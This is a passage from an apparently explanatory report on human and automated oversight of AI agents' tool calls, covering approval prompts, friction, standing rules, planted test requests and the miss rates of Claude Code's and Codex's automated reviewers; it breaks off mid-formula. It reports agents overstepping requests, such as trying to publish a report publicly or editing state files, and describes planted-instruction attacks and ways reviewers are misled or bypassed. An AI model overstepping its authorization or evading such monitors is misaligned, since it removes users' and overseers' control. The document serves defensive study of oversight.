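AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision about an action's tier if the model has read the same untrusted material as the agent. A malicious web page could cause the model to classify a dangerous action as routine. Fixed rules resist this manipulation, but it is hard to write rules that identify the uncertain cases Microsoft wants people to see.

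Yan tested how well a language model could sort 120 tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, a rule that blocked one category missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When the system sent low-confidence cases to the user, the share missed fell to 11%, but the share wrongly blocked rose to 7%. The test used ordinary descriptions, and deceptive ones might have caused more mistakes.

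Under AWS's recommended tiers, people would no longer see most read requests. Two of the seven excessive actions in Yan's study only read data, namely the user's bank transactions and private messages. Both would have run without a prompt under these tiers, even though an agent can later leak what it has read.

### Oversight before a run begins

People can also make the important decisions before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

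The developers did much of their oversight before a run. Some restricted what the agent could do, and one kept a list of things it must never delete. Others maintained a file of instructions about the project, which one called "the most important asset". They also worked out plans with the agent, questioned its choices and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. Many split large jobs into small tasks that changed only a few files, so they could check each result more easily.

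The interviewees rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Agents now work alone for much longer, so these habits may have changed since the interviews.

Developers preparing an agent often didn't know how much detail it needed, and some relied on the default settings. Written instructions are also not enforced limits. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the instruction had dropped out of the model's limited working text, as Summer Yue's did.

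Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with a single one. People seem to take that decision more seriously, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Nobody has published a measurement of how much approving plans reduces the number of prompts, and a plan leaves out details that the agent will settle later.

The developers in the interviews often treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan," and didn't care what happened in between. This is risky because agents don't always follow their plans. An approved plan gives firmer control if software turns it into limits on what the agent can do. For example, if the plan names two websites, the software can make the agent ask before visiting a third.

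### Permissions that last

Some prompts let the user approve similar actions in advance. Salerno and colleagues note that Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for the session or longer. An approval that expires with the session limits the damage from a hasty "yes", but while it lasts, the user sees none of the actions it covers.

AWS recommends tying each lasting permission to a particular command, type of input or resource, and letting people review and withdraw it later. The riskiest actions should either be ineligible for lasting permission or need fresh approval at regular intervals. AWS says companies should never approve all future actions of a given type, because that removes human oversight of them.

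Many Claude Code users do roughly that by setting broad standing rules for shell commands. The program's automatic mode now ignores the broadest of these rules, so that its automated reviewer still checks the commands they cover. The rules apply again if the user switches to another mode.

A narrow rule would be safer. Someone who often sends files to one colleague could let the agent email that colleague without asking and keep the approval prompt for all other recipients. The attachment would still need a separate check, because the agent could send that colleague the wrong file.

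### When people write their own rules

Yan tested whether people without a software background could protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The study had 113 participants in three groups and simulated a day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. In one group, 34 people approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let eight actions run and sent the participant the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the user's request.

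The third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information), participants chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act.

| | Approval for every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
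| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that the share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people with standing rules than among people asked to approve every action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

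Most of the rules only postponed a decision, because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for all four categories. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

Standing rules also account for little of the drop from 18.0 to 10.9 prompts. Five of the 18 actions, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically whatever rules people wrote, so the rules removed only about two prompts per person. The time saved was too small and variable to rule out chance.

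It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so many excessive actions. The comparison of approval rates is slightly unfair, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, and these may have been the most cautious participants. But that can't explain the whole difference. Even if we count the 46 actions that rules settled automatically as refusals, the group with standing rules still approved 54% of all excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything.

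Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't test this, and participants reported a similar sense of control in all three groups. The group that wrote rules saw fewer prompts but approved more of the excessive actions, so fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In the decision rule, asking less often saves time but may not raise the catch rate.

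Broad categories made firm rules difficult. A ban on sending information would have blocked the public post about the user's travels, but also the message the user had asked the assistant to send to a roommate. This doesn't explain every choice. Both private-data actions were excessive, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. Yet 23 of the 35 participants, who couldn't know in advance which actions the assistant would propose, chose "ask".

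Participants also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about examples similar to some of the later actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an example but set the category's rule to "ask", and in 24 of those they approved the matching action. A prompt gives people a chance to reconsider, which can help when circumstances change but can also lead them to approve a plausible request that they had sensibly ruled out earlier.

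The three designs differed in several ways, so the result applies to each design as a whole. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the first random assignment, but the gap was similar (25.0 points) among the originally assigned participants. Participants supervised a fictional assistant and had none of their own money or data at risk, so they may have said yes more readily than they would in real life.

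Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover and how often "ask" would lead to a prompt. The software could also use repeated decisions to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient, and ask the user to confirm them.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Software could also predict a user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked about 200 people whether an imaginary assistant could share information needed for a task, such as passport details to book a trip. Participants could answer for that occasion only or tell the assistant to always or never share the information. To predict their answers, the researchers combined a language model, which read each person's earlier answers, with a method that looked for people who had made similar choices.

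The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but always allowing access would have been right 69% of the time. The system also allowed 15.2% of the requests that the user would have refused.

With no history of a user's decisions, the system was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always allowing. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had the user's answers about one to four earlier tasks.

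When the system made only high-confidence predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of the requests, and it would have had to ask the user about the rest. The study did not measure how many prompts the predictions would remove in everyday use.

The researchers tested the system only on decisions where people had answered "always" or "never", which made up about 45% of each person's answers on average. The system's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle cases where people want to decide each time, the option most of Yan's participants chose.

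A system can correctly predict that a user would approve an action and still make a bad decision, because the user may be mistaken. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of information, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those answers would share the information again without a prompt that might let the user notice the mistake.

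## Does added friction make reviewers more careful?

Designers can add friction to approval requests, meaning extra time or effort between seeing the prompt and approving the action. Friction is useful if it makes the reviewer consider the information the decision depends on. Disabling "Allow" for five seconds before an email goes out may only delay an approval the user has already decided to give. If the user instead has to type the intended recipient's address before seeing the one the agent chose, they can catch a wrong recipient. Number matching uses effort in a similar way for logins.

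Useful friction should reduce approvals of harmful requests more than approvals of harmless ones. When researchers doubled the forced wait on a permission dialog from five seconds to ten, the share of people who granted a suspicious request fell from 27% to 19%, and the share who granted a harmless one fell from 36% to 24%. Each group had only about 35 people, but the longer wait seems to have made people less likely to approve both kinds of request.

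### Making people handle the text

In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed a line of its text. With an ordinary pop-up, the share who responded to the change fell by two-thirds as repetition increased. More people responded when the design delayed their answer. Some designs still lost part of their effect with repetition, but the two that made people interact with the changed line did not.

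*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of adding friction to a prompt. Swiping required the user to move the cursor across a line of text from left to right before "Yes" was enabled. Retyping required the user to type out the line, with pasting blocked. Swiping became faster with repetition while retyping stayed slow, so the original researchers recommended swiping.

Busse and colleagues then repeated the swiping test online with 1,236 people and added payments. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and lost everything they had earned if they missed an instruction. They followed instructions more often with money at stake, especially when the bonus was larger. Losing their earnings once also made them slightly more attentive, at least for a while. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) notes that this study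 differed from the original in its payments and statistical analysis.

Answering pop-ups was the participants' main task in these experiments, so people busy with other work might notice less. Users can also handle text without understanding it. For example, a user could copy an address correctly without noticing that it belongs to the wrong Priya.

### Confirming moves in Connect Four

In *When Friction Helps*, Chen, Lougaris and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of friction, the confirmation window of a cryptocurrency wallet. People with wallet experience played Connect Four against a computer, and each move went onto a blockchain and was final. Players confirmed every move in their wallet in one version, while software authorized the moves automatically in the other.

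The study's main comparison uses 39 of the 109 eligible participants. They played both versions in a balanced order over their first four games, and won 21.2% of games with confirmation and 9.5% without it (p = 0.044). A program also scored each move from 0 to 1 against the available alternatives, and the average was 0.698 with confirmation and 0.647 without (p = 0.022). An earlier group, assigned a version at random for each game, showed differences in the same direction, but its gap in win rates was not statistically significant.

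Although the confirmation step helped players, they agreed more strongly that they performed well without it (5.48 on a seven-point scale) than with it (3.61). They also found confirming more frustrating, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have removed the step.

Thirty-five players cancelled a total of 66 moves at the confirmation window and chose another column. Average move quality rose from 0.616 for the cancelled moves to 0.737 for their replacements. The new move was better in 30 cases, equal in 21 and worse in 15.

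Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually poor result to be followed by a more ordinary one, could explain part of this improvement. The cancelled moves were worse than average, so their replacements would probably have been better even if players took no extra care. If the replacements had only matched the 0.698 average, quality would still have risen by 0.082, about two-thirds of the actual gain. This comparison is rough, because players may have cancelled mostly in difficult positions. Still, noticing a poor move is valuable in itself, and the window let players replace it.

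The difference in win rates doesn't depend on the cancelled moves, but it may not carry over to people approving AI agents' actions. The players had just studied the board and were confirming their own moves, so a pause let them reconsider a decision they already understood. Someone approving an agent's command first has to work out what the command does and why the agent proposed it, and may be inclined to trust it.

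Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the mistakes also differ. Players failed to foresee an opponent's trap, while wallet users more often overlook a fee or misread a permission. The researchers didn't record thinking time, so they can't tell whether the extra seconds or the act of confirming helped. Four games are also too few to show whether players would eventually confirm without thinking.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

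Cognitive forcing means interrupting a decision so that people think it through before relying on a shortcut. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the questions.

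Some designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one had participants answer first and then let them revise, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one showed it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
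| Found the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that participants lost when they saw wrong suggestions. It barely changed overall accuracy, so participants must have made worse use of the correct suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. An approver who changed in the same way would catch more harmful actions but also refuse more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile only if approving a harmful action did much more damage than refusing a harmless one.

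The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a plain wait may have worked about as well as deciding first. But participants could study the meal and form their own answer while they waited. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, describes a similar result for email, where making people wait a few seconds before they could click a link made them less susceptible to phishing but took more time. A delay is probably more useful when people haven't yet decided and have the relevant evidence in front of them.

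Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI to generate ideas, one participant copied the AI's output word for word and rejected added friction. The people who most need friction may therefore be the least willing to accept it.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success on the complete task from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such work and from 3% to 6% among those who don't, though the smaller increase could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so the evidence of unequal benefits depends on the measure.

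### Later tests of cognitive forcing

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) found that forcing designs did not prevent the damage from bad AI suggestions. Thirty-four employees of a large company wrote answers to personnel questions with help from an AI, and half of its suggestions contained invented information. The forcing designs had them write an answer first, read the source document first or look at highlighted passages. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. But participants used only 13% of the bad suggestions, compared with 92% of the good ones, so there was little overreliance to reduce.

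Many agents ask users to approve a plan, so Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking reviewers questions about plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third had to do both. A fourth group answered no extra questions.

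People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than people who answered "what if" questions but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half those of the no-question group (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions, but these results don't show that asking them is better than asking no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most flawed drafts.

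Having people decide before they see the AI's advice also has mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews one study in which this made no significant difference to accuracy, and others in which experts who decided first made too little use of more accurate AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a stricter separation, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a tiebreaker settles disagreements. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, even with explanations, unless the people were no better than chance.

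An email agent could use this idea by asking the user to name the recipient and attachment in advance, then comparing the answers with its proposed action. This would also give the user some practice, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend unaided work. But a developer who had to write every command before seeing the agent's version would hardly need the agent, so this kind of friction suits only a few important actions. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar limit in a study of highlighted text, where readers skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much.

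### Warnings that change their appearance

Polymorphic warnings change their colours, layout or animation so that people don't get used to one design. Busse and colleagues describe brain-imaging research in which these warnings reduced habituation, including over a week of repeated exposure. But people who pay attention to a warning don't necessarily obey it.

In a three-week field experiment, 102 university students had the job of installing and ranking apps on their own phones. They saw about five permission warnings each weekday, and roughly a third of the warnings listed a permission that the researchers had told them to refuse, such as permission to delete their photos. At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%.

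The benefit lasted for three weeks, but the changing warnings also became less effective. If they continued to decline at the same rate, they would reach 55% after about nine weeks. Each student saw only about 70 warnings during the experiment, while a busy coding agent can produce that many prompts in a day. Nothing bad happened to students who installed the risky apps, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms.

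*SoK* also predicts that changing warnings will eventually lose their effect. *APOLLO* (2024), a paper on a tool for explaining phishing emails, reports no known browser or email program that used such warnings for phishing. Constant changes might make a fake prompt harder to recognize, because users wouldn't know what a genuine one looked like. Changing a prompt's colours also doesn't explain a command that the reviewer doesn't understand.

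### Planted threats in airport screening

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, so they get little practice and almost no feedback on whether they would catch one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that screeners then see threats more often and get feedback on their performance. The system also records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats they catch. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

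Screeners at the airport in this study caught 88% of the planted threats. Their catch rate for real weapons could be lower, because some of the test images looked fake. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 test images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

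Riz à Porta and colleagues consider the system useful because most of the images looked realistic. They expect the feedback to improve detection by motivating people, but their study didn't test this.

In the same way, a company could occasionally plant a harmful request among an agent's approval prompts, record the approver's answer, and then reveal the test. The program that executes tool calls would have to block the planted action whatever the answer. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) proposes similar tests for people who supervise high-risk AI systems. These would check whether supervisors detect faulty outputs, which a checklist covering training and stop buttons can't establish.

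### Estimating an approver's catch rate

Suppose an approver refuses three of 20 planted requests. The estimated catch rate is 3/20, or 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The approver might miss almost everything or catch more than a third of the harmful requests. For larger samples, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[c × (1 − c) / n]

where c is the observed catch rate and n is the number of planted requests. At a catch rate of 15%, a margin of five percentage points requires about 196 planted requests. An approver who received one each working day would need around nine months to complete them. Ten approvers could complete 200 in a month, but the result would be a team average. Its true margin of error would probably be wider than the formula suggests, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

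Planting test requests more often would give results sooner but could also change approvers' behaviour. Because of the low-prevalence effect, approvers may be more careful when one prompt in 20 is a test than when harmful requests are extremely rare. The extra care is welcome while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate wouldn't show how approvers perform without them.

The result also depends on which requests the company plants. Most players in scalex.dev's game caught the obviously destructive commands, so a test with only those would make approvers look better than they are. The company should also measure how often approvers refuse legitimate requests.

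Planted requests could also show whether a particular kind of friction works. A company could randomly assign some approvers to type the recipient's address and others to use the ordinary prompt, then compare how often each group catches planted requests and wrongly refuses legitimate ones. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 15% to 30%, it would need about 120 planted requests in each group, and more if each person answered several.

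### Cost, deception and resentment

At 30 seconds per request and $60 an hour, reviewing 200 planted requests would cost $100. Writing realistic ones that fit each approver's current work would probably cost more. Busse and colleagues describe a related approach, in which a dialog tells users that someone else may read their answers. It resisted habituation in a laboratory study, but they consider it impractical in many settings because it requires auditing.

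Planted requests also deceive approvers. A company can be more open by telling them that it will run tests, but not when, and this warning may itself encourage care. Approvers also need to know afterwards which requests were fake, or they may waste time investigating an attack that never happened.

People are more likely to resent the tests if a low score can affect their pay or job. Twenty test requests are too few to justify those consequences. An approver who refused six would score twice as high as one who refused three, but the difference could easily be chance. Punishing misses would also encourage people to refuse anything unusual or warn one another about the tests. If most approvers miss the same request, the company should examine the approval prompt before blaming them.

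## Can an automated reviewer replace routine approvals?

The companies behind Claude Code and Codex have tried handing most of the reviewing to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes. Tests of Claude Code's reviewer have found that it misses 7% to 81% of harmful actions, depending on what the testers counted as harmful.

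### How Claude Code's auto mode handles a tool call

In auto mode, each tool call goes through a series of checks that Anthropic documents in detail. With a few exceptions, they work like this:

1. The program applies the user's standing rules, apart from the broadest allow rules.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the program allows actions that only read information and edits to files in the project folder.
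3. A second model, called the classifier, checks everything else, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.
4. If the classifier allows the call, it runs. If the classifier blocks it, Claude receives a reason and either looks for a safer route or asks the user.
5. After repeated blocks, the program returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

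Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the files and web pages Claude has opened, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some context, a drawback Anthropic accepts. For example, if Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job ID or invented it.

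The version released in March 2026 decided in two stages. A quick first stage, set to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. A slower second stage then reasoned about the stopped actions and cut that figure to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that should have been blocked, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

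Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. Organizations set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval, and administrators at other organizations can turn auto mode off.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

Codex relies first on its sandbox, which lets the agent edit files in its workspace and run local commands without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to use the network, edit files outside the workspace or open a new website.

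The reviewer is another Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it sees the results of earlier tool calls, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It therefore has more information, but planted instructions can also reach it.

After a denial, Codex tells the main agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. The agent must find a safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still deny it.

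In an illustration that Trębacz and colleagues drew from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Manual approval would have interrupted a person 720 times.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, compared with 97% for people using Claude Code. On artificial test cases, however, it denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped and 99.3% of planted-instruction attacks, which were of three kinds. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead it. They add that an agent hiding its intentions could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

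According to OpenAI, a person is still the default reviewer in Codex. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can choose it (OpenAI, *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide).

### What people caught that the classifier missed

In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic also ran the same 1,053 commands past auto mode. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

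| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. The commands the classifier missed may have looked less alarming to people too. If so, a hurried person is a poor backup for the classifier, because both tend to miss the same commands.

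An attentive expert could add much more. The testers approved 800 commands that the classifier recognized as dangerous, so they probably failed mainly because they weren't reading closely, and their performance is weak evidence of what close reading would find. An expert who caught half of the 116 would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5%. The expert might also have information the classifier lacks, such as which database holds customer records. The testers didn't have this advantage because they weren't working on their own projects.

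The comparison also lacks a figure for how often auto mode wrongly refused the testers' harmless commands. The 0.4% rate from March is encouraging, but it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Harm in real sessions and outside tests

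Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where a 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. A model assigned the scores, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

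The percentages depend on which sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 20 seriously harmful sessions, all flagged, but the safety systems flagged 320 sessions in total in manual mode and 830 in auto mode. The seriously harmful share would be about 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind its figures or the share of all sessions that were flagged.

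Users also chose which mode to use. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer than routine manual approval, but showing this would require comparing similar tasks.

Outside testers focused on deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions. None succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance explains most of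 this result.

In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

### When the request is ambiguous

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the worst result for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems, such as cleaning up stored files. Each request made the user's general aim clear but left open exactly which items the agent should change, how far it should go or how risky the work was. They then compared the agent's 253 changes with an answer key and found that auto mode had missed 81.0% of the harmful ones.

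More than a third of the changes never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Of the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block was almost useless for judging whether an action was harmful.

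Most of the disagreement between the tests comes from the cases they used:

| Test of auto mode | What counted as harmful | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | An artificial attack inserted into coding work | 7% |
| Anthropic's experiment with testers | A clearly dangerous command | 11% |
| Anthropic's real cases from March | An action that an employee refused or that was flagged later | 17% |
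| Ji and colleagues' benchmark | A change beyond what an ambiguous request allowed | 81% |

A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever asks for it, but a command that cancels three jobs is harmful only if one of them belongs to somebody else, and the command doesn't show whose they are. Anthropic's real cases came closer to this problem. In the cases it failed to block, the classifier usually detected the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), as permission for something drastic. However, those cases included only actions that somebody had noticed, which may have been the more obvious ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

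The paper dates from early April 2026, when auto mode was still a research preview (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), so the 81% describes an early version. Anthropic has since added many rules, including one that blocks the deletion of certain resources that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name. That rule might catch some of the benchmark's cases, but the classifier still doesn't check ordinary edits in the project folder.

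*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) reused three of the benchmark's four types of task but didn't retest auto mode. The researchers built a reviewer that, like Anthropic's, saw the user's words and the proposed command but not the agent's reasoning. In one version of the test, they added a sentence to each request explaining which part of the system it concerned. With the reviewer, the agent changed something in 58 of 96 runs and hit a wrong target in 25 of those 58. Without a reviewer, it changed something in 35 runs and hit a wrong target in 14 of them. The share of changes that hit a wrong target was therefore nearly the same with the reviewer (43%) as without it (40%).

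All the wrong targets came from requests about a range of items, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". The agent decided which jobs this meant before the reviewer saw the command, and the reviewer couldn't check that choice. Showing the reviewer the agent's stated goal made it refuse more often but didn't clearly reduce the share of changes that went wrong. In another design, a second model wrote the commands. Telling that model to decline when unsure made no difference, because a precise but mistaken list of jobs gave it no reason to be unsure.

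### Running a command before judging it

Some facts that a command leaves out are available on the computer. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". A separate file in each project defines what "clean" does, so a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell whether it will delete temporary files or the source code.

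*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a command before a model reviews it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, cuts off the network, runs the command and records what happens. The model then receives a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempted network connections and passwords the command read. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

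They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so a reviewer could separate the two only by learning what the tool did. With the same model as reviewer, the results depended heavily on the evidence it received:

| Evidence given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
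|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer prevented slightly more harm when it used predicted effects than when it used observed ones, but only because it also blocked most of the harmless tasks. Observing the effects gave it a reason to allow those tasks.

Wu and colleagues also put Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the danger was less often hidden inside a tool, it fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both versions used a small OpenAI model as the reviewer and another company's model as the agent. This makes the comparison between them fairer, but it also means the built-in classifier's figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

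Caper typically needed about three seconds for a decision, roughly the same as a reviewer without the report. It can run a database update on a snapshot and detect that tables have disappeared, but, like YoloFS, it can't take back a sent email. A hostile program might also detect the rehearsal and avoid doing harm until the rehearsal ended, and Wu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed for Caper. A report listing the jobs a command cancelled also wouldn't show which jobs the user had meant to cancel.

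### What remains for people

People still set the reviewer's limits. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts the project folder and the online copies of the project already linked to it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organization can add other code repositories, storage and websites that it trusts. A company using Codex can likewise write its own policy for the reviewer. Each of these decisions covers many actions, so a mistake can do more damage than one careless approval. But people can make these decisions without an agent waiting for an answer.

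The user is also the best source on what an ambiguous request meant. In *Intent Contracts*, no version of the system changed a wrong item when the user had identified the items exactly. A short question before the work begins ("Do you mean only your own jobs, or everyone's?") could therefore prevent errors that a later check of the command would miss. Auto mode slightly discourages such questions by encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping. But it does require users to be specific when they override a block. Telling Claude "you can force-push", for example, doesn't permit it to overwrite a branch's history unless the user also says which branch.

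Requests that reach a person after a block may be easier to review well because a smaller share of them is harmless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's March tests, it will block about 0.8 harmful actions and four harmless ones per 1,000. About one blocked action in six would be harmful, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But people may still not review these requests carefully. In Yan's study, people with an automated reviewer approved 46% of the excessive actions it sent them.

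For high-stakes actions, the earlier test for asking a person needs one more factor. A person's review is worth adding when

p × L × m × d > c

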